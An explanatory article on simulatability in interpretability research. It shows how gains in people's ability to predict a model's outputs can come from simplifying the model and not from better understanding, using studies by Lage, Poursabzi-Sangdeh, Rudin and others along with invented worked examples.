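# Study designs that separate users' better understanding of an AI model from a simpler model

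## Predicting a model's output, and the two ways a score can rise

In machine learning, simulatability is how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs on inputs whose outputs they have not seen. The model can be any program that has learned from data to turn an input into an output, such as a loan application into an approval or a refusal, or a question into an answer. Interpretability researchers, who try to make models understandable to people, often use simulatability to test understanding. They show people an explanation of the model, ask them to predict its outputs, and take a better score as a sign that the explanation worked.

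A score can also rise because someone changed the model between tests and made it easier to predict. In that case, even people who have learned nothing about the model will score better. Between 2016 and 2026, researchers tried several study designs that help distinguish this cause from better understanding.

### Two tests of prediction

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used "simulatability" to mean a property of the model. He wrote that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once. That person could take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton concluded that an interpretable model, on this definition, is a simple model, but he did not think this favoured any one family of models. A deep enough decision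 tree, which sorts each case through a chain of yes-or-no questions, can be less transparent than a compact neural network, despite the reputation of decision trees for being easy to follow. A tree with many branches can also take little work to follow, because any single case passes down only one of them.

So simplicity was part of the definition from the start. Making a model smaller is a legitimate way to increase simulatability in Lipton's sense, although Lipton warned against giving up predictive power without a good reason. The difficulty arises when researchers use simulatability to measure what people have learned.

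Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted researchers to measure interpretability by experiment, and two of the experiments they listed ask people to simulate the model. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". For example, a bank clerk reads a short account of how a lending program weighs income against debt, then predicts that the program will refuse a new application. If it does, the clerk scores a point, even if the applicant would have repaid the loan.

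In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation, a person gets an input, an output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to produce a different, desired output. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for variants, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used one that is easier to run at scale because participants don't have to invent the change. The person sees an input and the model's output on it, then predicts the output on an altered version of that input. Later studies adopted this version, including *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). In its example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and its explanation is that all birds can fly. The sensible prediction is that it will also answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly.

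Simulation accuracy is the share of test items on which a person correctly predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is true. Task accuracy is the share of items on which the model gives the true answer. If the model wrongly answers that penguins can fly, correctly predicting that answer raises a person's simulation accuracy, even though the answer lowers the model's task accuracy.

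Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) gave a similar pair of tasks to 1,000 participants, who had to run a model on a given input and say what it would output after a small change. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) states the counterfactual test compactly. A simulator P predicts the model's answer to an altered input x′, first from (x, y, x′), where x is the original input and y is the model's answer to it, and then from (x, y, e, x′), where e is the explanation. The score without e is the no-explanation baseline, and the model stays the same throughout, so the difference between the two scores is due to the explanation. Simulators can be people, or language models, which are used because people are slow and expensive.

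### What a correct prediction is evidence of

These tests are appealing partly for practical reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended simplified tasks like these when experiments with the real audience, such as doctors, are hard to arrange, or when the researcher has no particular use of the model in mind.

The better reason is that prediction requires some working picture of the model. Chen and colleagues call this a mental model and argue that people need a correct one to know what a system can and cannot do, and so to avoid trusting it too much. One of their examples shows how a sensible explanation can spoil that picture. They asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that bacon is pork and that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly,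 but GPT-4 answered no. Because the explanation looks sound on its own, it takes a prediction test to find the fault.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 people on attribution methods. These methods mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output. How much they helped varied widely from one real-world scenario to the next.

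Someone who cannot predict a model at all probably doesn't understand its behaviour, but people can predict a model well and still be wrong about why it behaves as it does. The bank clerk might notice that the program refuses nearly everyone from one district and predict refusals on that basis, when the program ignores addresses and relies on debt, which is high there. The clerk will predict well until a debt-free applicant from that district applies. Counterfactual questions are more likely to reveal this mistake, since they can change the address and leave the debt the same.

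People who predict a model's output well may still fail to notice when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 participants on a model of apartment prices. Participants who saw the workings of a version with only two inputs were the best at predicting its outputs. They were no better at following its advice when the advice was good, and seeing the workings could even make people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. Buçinca and Gajos (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found more broadly that results on artificial tasks, such as predicting an AI's decision, did not predict the results when people made actual decisions with the AI's help.

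These points limit how useful a gain in people's knowledge would be, but a score can also rise without any such gain.

### A model that always answers "yes"

Suppose the bank replaces its lending program with one that approves every application. After a few examples, anyone can predict its output perfectly, so simulation accuracy is 100 per cent. The program also passes Lipton's strict test, since a person can hold all of it in mind and run it almost instantly. But nobody knows any more than before about how income and debt affect a loan decision, or how the old program used them, because the new program's only rule is to approve.

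A score that rewards ease of prediction does not rule out a constant model, which gives the same output for every input, though no researcher would present such a model as a success. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) selected models by how quickly people could predict their outputs. For complex models, they used a formula that would give a constant model the top mark on every input. Only their separate requirement for task accuracy excludes such a model.

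Real changes are less extreme than this one. A team might reduce the number of inputs a model uses, or train it to give more regular answers, and give people an explanation at the same time. Some of the improvement then comes from people learning about the model, and some from the model being easier to predict, as in the always-yes case but to a lesser degree.

### Splitting the gain

To say how much of each there is, write S(u, m) for the simulation accuracy of users in knowledge state u on model m. For a test of n items,

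S(u, m) = 100 × (number of items on which the user's prediction equals the output of m) ÷ n,

averaged over the users. Let u0 stand for users before they have learned anything from the explanation and u1 for users afterwards, m0 for the original model and m1 for the modified one. The test items stay the same in every case. Users also get the same short look at sample outputs of whichever model they are about to predict, so u0 does not mean total ignorance. There are four combinations, and the numbers below are invented.

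| | Original model (m0) | Modified model (m1) |
|---|---|---|
| Users before learning (u0) | 60 | 78 |
| Users after learning (u1) | 63 | 85 |

Between the top left and the bottom right the score rises by 25 points. One can get from one corner to the other by two routes. If the users learn first and the model changes afterwards, the gain splits like this:

S(u1, m1) − S(u0, m0) = [S(u1, m0) − S(u0, m0)] + [S(u1, m1) − S(u1, m0)] = 3 + 22.

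If the model changes first and the users learn afterwards, it splits like this:

S(u1, m1) − S(u0, m0) = [S(u1, m1) − S(u0, m1)] + [S(u0, m1) − S(u0, m0)] = 7 + 18.

In both lines the first bracket is the understanding part, where only the users change, and the other bracket is the simplification part, where only the model does. Both lines are correct. They differ because the same learning is worth 3 points on the original model and 7 on the modified one, and the difference between those values is the interaction:

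S(u1, m1) − S(u0, m1) − S(u1, m0) + S(u0, m0) = 85 − 78 − 63 + 60 = 4.

Perhaps the users picked up a rule of thumb that fits the original model loosely and the modified model closely. Those 4 points then require both the learning and the change to the model, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Dividing them evenly would give 5 points for understanding and 20 for simplification, but that split is arbitrary. The relevant figure for the users' learning depends on which model people will go on to use. It is 3 points for the original model and 7 for the modified one. In either case, a study that credited the explanation with the whole 25-point gain would overstate its effect more than threefold.

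The interaction can also be negative. If m1 is the always-yes program, both entries in the right-hand column become 100. Learning still raises the score by 3 points on the original model but by 0 on the modified one, so the interaction is −3.

If the model changes along with the users, an ordinary before-and-after study measures only the 60 and the 85, which aren't enough to determine how much of the gain came from each change. If informed users had scored 84 on the original model and uninformed users had scored 61 on the modified one, the study would have reported the same 25-point gain, and 24 of those points would have come from better understanding.

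Some studies measure less than that. In the user test of *ReShap* (2026), 50 people looked at situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and inferred which action the tree would choose. The researchers had picked the tree partly because it played better than the original policy, a game-playing program that had learned by trial and error, so the two cannot always act alike. The test fills only the bottom-right cell. It measures how well people can read the tree, but not how well they would predict the original policy or how they would have done without the tree. Chen and colleagues also ran their simulation test only with explanations present, but people predicted the same model that had produced the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds a round without explanations for comparison.

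Researchers have four main remedies. They can keep the model fixed, as Hase and Bansal did when they tested the same people before and after an explanation, so the model cannot get simpler between the two tests. They can let people learn with the modified model and then test them on the original, which supplies the missing 63. They can compare the two models' task accuracy, which shows whether a model became predictable by getting worse at its task. Or they can test people on hard counterfactual items, which are altered inputs that people can't answer by guessing, so a good score requires knowledge of this particular model.

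### Easier to predict without being smaller

Comparing task accuracy would expose the always-yes program, but it helps much less when a model becomes easier to predict because it has improved. Suppose the users know the subject well and predict the true answer every time. Their simulation accuracy then equals the model's task accuracy. If retraining raises the model's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent, their score also rises from 70 to 90, though they have learned nothing about the model. Under the table's definition, this is simplification even if the retrained model is larger and more intricate than the old one, because its outputs are easier to predict for people who have learned nothing new.

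A model can also become easier to predict by making mistakes where people do, simply because a user who gets a question wrong will often get it wrong in the same way as the model. Lipton remarked that people may care about which examples a model gets right as well as how many, and that they might more readily hand control to a model that makes the kinds of mistakes humans make.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested how well language models acting as simulators could predict a model's outputs with no knowledge of that model. In one condition the simulators received only a description of a classification task and the names of the categories, with no sample outputs and no explanation. The researchers had balanced the items so that the model was right on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent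 on average. On several datasets the simulators scored above 70 per cent, which requires reproducing more than 40 per cent of the model's errors.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained a language model so that its written reasoning would help a second language model predict its answers to altered questions. On two of the four datasets in that experiment, one of moral judgements and one of legal questions, the predictions improved, but so did those of a predictor that never saw the reasoning. The gain on those two datasets came from the model's answers becoming more consistent. Task accuracy typically moved by no more than one or two points across the experiments, so comparing it before and after training would have given little sign of this change.

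## 2016–2018: models chosen because people could predict them, and their task accuracy

Within two years of Lipton's 2016 definition, researchers were building models to satisfy it. They openly changed the model because they wanted one that was easier to predict. To show that it still did its job, they had to compare task accuracy.

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained neural networks under a penalty for being hard to imitate with a small decision tree. The penalty came from fitting a tree to the network's outputs and counting how many yes-or-no questions an average case passes through before it reaches an answer. Training then minimised

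λ × (average path length of the tree) + (prediction loss on the training data),

where λ sets how much extra loss is acceptable in exchange for a shorter path. Path length moves in jumps, which the usual training methods cannot follow, so Wu and colleagues trained a second, small network to estimate it from the first network's parameters.

This method uses a number computed from the tree in place of a person trying to predict the model. Lage and colleagues doubted that any single number was an adequate substitute. They compared four (average path length, average number of different features on a path, total number of nodes, and total number of features used) and found that the best model by one measure could rank low by another. They also cited a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. For these reasons, they included people in the search for a model.

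### Searching 500 trees with a stopwatch

Lage and colleagues looked for the model M with the highest value of p(X|M) × p(M). The first factor is high if M fits the data X well, and the second is high if people find M easy to predict. The first takes little computation, but measuring the second for each model requires a user study, so they started with accuracy.

The researchers trained 500 decision trees for each dataset, varying the maximum depth from 1 to 7 and choosing several other settings at random so that the trees would differ. The mushroom trees classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and the census trees predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers kept mushroom trees with an accuracy of at least 0.95 and census trees with an accuracy of at least 0.8. The best trees reached 1 and 0.83, respectively, but the slightly lower thresholds left a more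 varied collection.

Then came the people. Participants saw a drawing of one tree and the feature values of one case, and had to say which label the tree would give. The human-interpretability score of tree M on input x depends on how long they took:

HIS(x, M) = max-RT − mean-RT(x, M) if mean-RT(x, M) ≤ max-RT, and 0 otherwise.

Here mean-RT is the average response time and max-RT is a cap that keeps out extreme values. Averaging over N sampled inputs gives the second factor, up to a constant:

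p(M) ∝ (1/N) × Σ HIS(xₙ, M).

If the cap were 60 seconds, for example, a tree that takes people 20 seconds would score 40, and one that takes them 35 seconds would score 25. The formula does not include correctness, so a quick wrong answer earns as much as a quick right one. Participants' accuracy stayed above 85 per cent, so careless guessing is unlikely to have driven the results, but the study optimised the speed of forward simulation, not its accuracy.

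Timing people on all 500 trees was out of the question. Lage and colleagues therefore fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a quantity at untested points from its values at tested ones and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. Two trees counted as close if they relied on the same features to a similar degree. For each untested tree the method gave an expected response time μ and an uncertainty σ, and the next quiz used the tree with the lowest

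μ − κσ, with κ = 1.

Suppose one tree has an expected time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 7. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 18 and 16, so the second tree is tested next because it could turn out to be much faster. The new response times then went into the Gaussian process, and the cycle repeated for 10 rounds, each a quiz of eight questions about one tree. Seven people took the census quizzes and nine took the mushroom quizzes. All were graduate students or postdocs in machine learning, and all completed the whole series.

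Response times fell over the rounds to about the same level as for the trees that did best on the computed measures. In the mushroom experiment, the search moved to trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and in the census experiment, to trees with the fewest features. The search used only response times, not these counts, so its move to small trees is fairly good evidence that people were faster because the trees were simpler.

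With so few participants, though, none of the differences were statistically significant. Timings had also been noisy in an earlier pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where one group averaged 31.62 seconds on a tree with medium-length paths and another averaged 30.94 seconds on a tree with long paths.

### Practice or a smaller tree

By the tenth quiz, participants had also had a lot of practice reading trees, which could have made them faster whatever tree they were given. To check this, Lage and colleagues had one user take the same quiz 10 times with the same tree, so any improvement had to come from the user. The average response time fell by about 2 seconds between the first quiz and the last. This was small compared with the differences in the main experiment, so the gain there probably came mostly from the model.

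This check is sensible, but one person is weak evidence. Someone who repeats identical questions can remember the answers, so 2 seconds may overstate how much this user gained from practice alone, though a slower reader might have gained more. A second group taking the quizzes in reverse order would have been a better test. If the trees made people faster, that group would have slowed down even as it gained experience.

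In the user study in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), participants used a network's explanations to complete a task. They needed 8.00 steps on average with a network trained to be easier to explain, against 11.45 with a normally trained network. An algorithmic agent also completed the task more easily with the modified network, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the network and its explanations, and would have appeared even if participants had not understood the model any better.

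*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019) reports a 1,000-person experiment that supports the link between a model's simplicity and the work of predicting it. Each participant worked through three models by hand. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said that they had tried throughout. They measured simplicity by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. In their example, a case that ends five levels down a decision tree takes 17 operations, and one that ends ten levels down takes 32.

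People took longer to simulate models that needed more operations. Some took more than 30 minutes to simulate a neural network with only three nodes in its hidden layer. Their accuracy was less closely related to the number of operations. It fell clearly with more operations for decision trees, but showed no clear trend within either of the other two kinds of model. Accuracy also differed a good deal between the three kinds.

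| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the small change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a yes or no) | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would have given 50 per cent on either question, and the 54 per cent for changed inputs to the neural network was not distinguishable from that. Slack and colleagues made up data simple enough for all three kinds of model to reach 100 per cent test accuracy, and the data had no real-world subject that participants might know about. The differences in the table therefore come from the work each model requires and how the researchers laid it out on the page, not from one model being better at its task or people knowing the true answers.

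### Plotting task accuracy against simulation accuracy

On real tasks, models rarely all score perfectly, so a model may become easier to predict by becoming less accurate. An accuracy threshold limits this loss but doesn't measure it. Lage and colleagues set no test data aside because they did not report accuracy on unseen cases. Their final tree could have been as much as 5 points less accurate than the best trees on the mushroom data, or 3 points on the census data. Their search did not favour the more accurate trees among those above the threshold, because p(X|M) was the same for all of them.

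An accuracy threshold also counts all errors equally. The mushroom data contained equal numbers of edible and poisonous examples, so a tree with 95 per cent accuracy could classify one in ten poisonous mushrooms as edible and still meet the threshold, if it made no other errors.

Researchers can make a fuller comparison by plotting task accuracy against simulation accuracy for the original model, the modified model and several deliberately simple models. In the lending example, informed users scored 63 on the original model and 85 on the modified one. The table adds invented task accuracies and three ordinary decision trees, each tested with equally well-informed users.

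| Model | Task accuracy | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84 | 63 |
| Modified model | 80 | 85 |
| Tree with 20 end points | 83 | 70 |
| Tree with 8 end points | 80 | 85 |
| Tree with 3 end points | 75 | 94 |

The trees show how much predictability a model gains as it loses task accuracy by becoming smaller. The modified model has the same task accuracy and simulation accuracy as the tree with eight leaves, so simplicity is enough to explain its gain in predictability. Had it kept a task accuracy of 84 with the same simulation accuracy of 85, the modification would have achieved something that shrinking a tree does not. But even that would not show that users had learned more. The models that Hase and Potts trained became more consistent while their accuracy barely changed, so on a plot like this they would appear to improve without losing accuracy.

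Wu and colleagues published plots of nearly this kind, with path length in place of human predictions. The vertical axis showed AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The plots compared their networks with ordinary decision trees and with networks simplified by standard penalties on the size of their parameters. On an artificial task, their networks reached an AUC near 0.9 with an average path length of 10, while networks under the standard penalties needed a path length of more than 25. In predicting outcomes for patients with sepsis, their networks' AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than that of networks under the standard penalties at path lengths from 2 to 10. Their networks usually had a higher AUC than the ordinary trees at short path lengths too.

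The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the networks, because their AUC and path length describe different models. An ordinary tree has both properties itself, whereas a network's path length is that of a tree that imitates it. The network and its imitating tree gave the same output on between 81 and 93 per cent of test cases, depending on the task, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would predict the network correctly only that often. The same problem arises whenever researchers test people on a surrogate instead of the complex model. Wu and colleagues showed their trees to clinicians, one of whom said that the sepsis trees helped him understand what the models might be doing, but the researchers did not measure how well anyone could predict the networks.

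Hoernle, Gal and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations*, applied the approach of Lage and colleagues to models that divide recordings of an ecology simulation at the New York Hall of Science into periods. This problem has no correct answers from which to calculate task accuracy, so they used statistical measures of fit instead. They also tested the models with 240 people, whose tasks included picking out the one picture that came from a different period. Ranking the models on both fit and human understanding showed that the best-fitting model was not the one people understood best, and that a model whose settings were inferred from the data was in the top five on fit and also did well with people.

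Recent work still reports the two scores side by side. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) ranks models by their predictive performance across a collection of datasets and, separately, by the share of questions a language model answers correctly from each model's printed description. In 43 of those questions, the language model has to predict the described model's output for a particular input.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

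Two models with the same accuracy can give different answers on individual cases. For example, two programs might each correctly decide whether to approve or reject 80 of 100 loan applications. If the first is wrong on applications 1 to 20 and the second on applications 21 to 40, they disagree on all 40. A clerk who had learned to predict the second program perfectly, and expected the same answers from the first, would predict the first correctly only 60 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

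The general rule is short. With yes-or-no outputs, two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share b of the inputs, then

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

As long as the two error rates add up to no more than 1, the disagreement rate can range from the difference between e₁ and e₂ to their sum. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, gives the same limits. For two models with 80 per cent accuracy, the range is 0 to 40 per cent. If their errors are independent, b, the share of inputs both get wrong, is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and they disagree on 32 per cent of inputs. Two unrelated models with this accuracy would therefore agree on 68 per cent of inputs by chance.

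The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, both models were right every time on the test data, so they could not disagree there. Disagreement matters most for hard tasks, where a modified model makes many errors and can make them on different inputs than the original model did.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) treats such conflicts as a property of the prediction problem, and describes how to count them across all models with close to the lowest error rate. A study that changes a model needs only the simplest version of this measure, which is the share of inputs on which the original and modified models give the same output. The measure has to compare the outputs themselves rather than only whether they are correct. Error consistency, a well-known alternative that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines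 AI Oversight* (2025) discusses, starts from how often two models are both right or both wrong. When there are three or more possible answers, two models can both be wrong but give different answers, so someone using one to predict the other would fail in those cases.

### Rudin's case for replacing the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using a simple model instead of the original one. She defined a black box as a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She objected that a separate explanation of such a model must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched it completely would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, people may not know which 10 per cent of cases it gets wrong.

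Rudin called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, and which takes more than 130 factors. She compared it with a list of three rules that a learning algorithm had found. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS and the rule list had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions, both of arrest and of no arrest.

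The algorithm behind the rule list puts an explicit price on simplicity. It minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

so with λ = 0.01 it adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. This is more informative than a threshold, because it states how much accuracy the designer would give up for each step towards a simpler model.

Rudin noted that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the example is better evidence that secrecy did not improve accuracy than that complexity did not. The rule list and COMPAS also may not flag the same people, even though their error rates are similar. Rudin's second example, a 2018 credit-scoring competition, tests complexity more directly. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models performed just as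 well.

Rudin also offered a reason to expect such cases. With finite data, many models often have nearly the same accuracy. These models form a Rashomon set, and a large set probably includes a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under stated assumptions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric version of the argument, which assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it. If the set of good models is wide enough to hold several complex models that lie far apart, each has a different simple model near it, so a wider set holds more simple models. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that these nearby simple models exist, which is not guaranteed for a given problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests testing for simple models by running many different kinds of learning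 algorithm on the data. If they all perform about equally well, an accurate simple model is more likely to exist.

The evidence on how often a simple model can match a black box's accuracy comes from scattered cases. For grading the ripeness of bananas, *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead* (2023) reports a decision tree within about 2.5 per cent of the accuracy of the best model. Of the 20 people it surveyed, 70 per cent would have given up about 5 per cent of accuracy for a more transparent decision. A review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), describes a comparison in which opaque combinations of models were only slightly more accurate. Rudin said that she had yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. These examples make it reasonable to try a simple model first,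 but not to assume that it will be as accurate, particularly for images or text, where Rudin's own examples of interpretable models are neural networks that no one could work through by hand.

Rudin's case also requires simple models to be easier for people to understand, but Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues did not find that they reliably are in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They compared models for public policy decisions and tested, among other things, how well people could anticipate the output. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin, but the interpretable models were no more explainable than the black boxes. Slack and colleagues did find a clear advantage for decision trees, but their models were small and participants could see the whole calculation.

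Replacing a model with a simpler one is an improvement if the simpler model is as accurate and people predict it better. A study should report this as an improvement in the system, not in users' understanding of the old model. A bank that replaces its lending program with a small decision tree gets a more predictable program, even if its clerks understand the old one no better. Rudin's argument makes this distinction more important. She expects simple models to exist because the data allow many good models that "predict differently from each other", so the simple model may decide many individual cases differently from the one it replaces.

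Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A bank that replaces a black box with an interpretable tree would need to publish the task accuracy of both programs and the share of applications on which they agree. Someone whom the old program refused last year could then see how reliable a guide the new tree is to that refusal.

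## 2018–2021: changing what people see while the predictions stay the same

When a bank replaces its lending program with a simpler one, many of its decisions change along with the rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed the rule alone by building a simple model and a more complicated one that gave the same predictions on the items they compared. They then varied how much of each model people could see. The first version of their paper appeared in 2018 and the final one, with four experiments, in 2021. They pre-registered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

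### Two formulas with the same answers

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. They saw eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both models were linear regressions, which multiply each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and add up the results. The simple model used two features:

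price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, so here they saw $1.0 million.

For the second model, the researchers kept those three numbers and fitted coefficients for the other six features. This model gives $957,560 for the same apartment, which also rounds to $1.0 million. Both models explained 82 per cent of the variance in prices. The researchers then selected apartments on which the rounded predictions agreed, using ten for training and ten for the main part of the test. They also matched the errors to the models' typical range, from about $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high, so that participants would not see an unusually good or bad sample.

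The experiment had a 2×2 design. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. A fifth group estimated prices without a model. Everyone saw all eight features, including the six that the two-feature model did not use.

### Better simulation, but no better use of the model

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Mechanical Turk. During training, they saw the model's prediction for each apartment, estimated the price themselves, and then learned the actual price. In the test, they guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

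Because the outputs were prices, the researchers measured the size of people's errors instead of the share of correct predictions. If m is the model's prediction and uₘ is the participant's guess at it, then

simulation error = |m − uₘ|.

They also measured how far the participant's own estimate was from the model's prediction and from the actual price. These are the averages for the ten ordinary test apartments:

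| Group | Simulation error | Own estimate's distance from the model | Own estimate's distance from the actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
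| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula simulated the model best. The difference from the other three groups was about twelve times its standard error (t(994) = −12.06), so chance is not a plausible explanation. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no coefficients.

People did not follow the simple, visible model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.5), although the researchers had expected them to. Following the visible model would have helped, since its rounded predictions for these ten apartments were off by only about $165,000 on average. Every group with a model estimated prices more accurately than the group without one, but people lost some of the benefit by adjusting the model's predictions.

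People who saw the simple formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the hidden eight-feature model. Their estimates did not reflect this difference, and it was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues cite a stronger warning about such ratings from Green and Chen, who found that people with more confidence in their own performance did worse.

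### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two test apartments had odd layouts that led both models to overprice them. Apartment 12, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. In the simple formula, the bathrooms alone add $1.05 million, and the total is $1,516,000. The eight-feature model gives $1,475,960. Both round to $1.5 million, so everyone with a model saw that figure. The apartment had no selling price, but the researchers were confident that $1.5 million was far too high, so a good correction meant guessing well below it.

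People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the $1.5 million than people who could not (p = 0.003). The researchers had pre-registered only that the groups would differ, but their intuition was that visible coefficients would help.

The evidence is less clear for apartment 11, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1.2 million and the eight-feature model $1.1 million. How far people's estimates were from the model's prediction did not differ reliably between the groups. But their estimates were further from the actual price when they could see coefficients, and people with any model did worse than people with none.

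Most participants may have been unfamiliar with New York prices, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to typical American ones. The simulation errors were in the same order as before. With visible coefficients, they were $12,000 for two features and $26,000 for eight. With hidden coefficients, they were $20,000 and $22,000. People again followed the simple visible model no more closely, and visible coefficients again made them worse at correcting the model's prediction for apartment 12.

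### Fixed outputs, different rules

The four groups correspond roughly to the four cells of the invented lending table. Hidden coefficients take the place of users before learning, and the eight-feature model takes the place of the original. Between the hidden eight-feature group and the visible two-feature group, simulation error falls by $107,000. In thousands of dollars, that fall splits in one of two ways:

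- showing the coefficients first, then cutting the features: (239 − 261) + (261 − 132) = −22 + 129
- cutting the features first, then showing the coefficients: (239 − 206) + (206 − 132) = 33 + 74

Showing people the model's coefficients reduced their error by $74,000 when the model had two and increased it by $22,000 when it had eight. The interaction is the difference between those effects, $96,000 (p < 0.0001). Most of the gain therefore required a short formula that people could see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers can check this split or try a different one.

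Comparing visible with hidden coefficients at the same number of features isolates presentation, because the model is the same in both groups. Comparing the two-feature model with the eight-feature model, both with visible coefficients, isolates the simplicity of the rule. Both groups are trying to predict the same ten prices, but the eight-feature formula takes much more work. This comparison gives the largest difference in the experiment, $129,000.

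So identical outputs alone do not rule out simplification. They do rule out some explanations for a better score, such as the simple model being less accurate on these apartments or giving more regular answers, as an always-yes program would. But the simple model's formula was still shorter, so the people in the two groups were trying to work out different rules. A study that reported only the fall from $239,000 to $132,000 might have concluded that people had come to understand the same model better, since the predictions had not changed.

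The extra work was also unnecessary for these apartments. Together, the six additional features never changed the eight-feature model's price by more than about $76,000, which was never enough to change the rounded answer. Participants could have ignored them, calculated with only bathrooms and square feet, and reached the same rounded prices as people with the short formula, but they had no way of knowing this. The number of terms may not have been the only problem. The coefficient for total rooms was negative, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought people might have found that confusing or taken it for a mistake.

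Even the two groups that saw no coefficients differed by $33,000. They saw the same apartments and predictions but had different information about the features the model used. Users who know that a model uses only two features already know something about it, so these groups are not a perfect stand-in for users who have learned nothing.

People in the visible groups could see the formula while they guessed, so their scores partly reflect how willing they were to do arithmetic. Anyone who did the sum for the two-feature model would have come within $40,000 of the displayed price every time. The average error of $132,000 suggests that many people estimated instead.

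People may also have remembered the rule. In a small preliminary study for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model or its prediction for that apartment. Participants who had seen the two-feature formula with earlier apartments made first estimates closer to the model's prediction than the other groups did. The researchers suspected that these participants had picked up the coefficients and were using them to price new apartments. This would be real learning, but users could also adopt the model's mistakes.

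### Why good simulators missed the error

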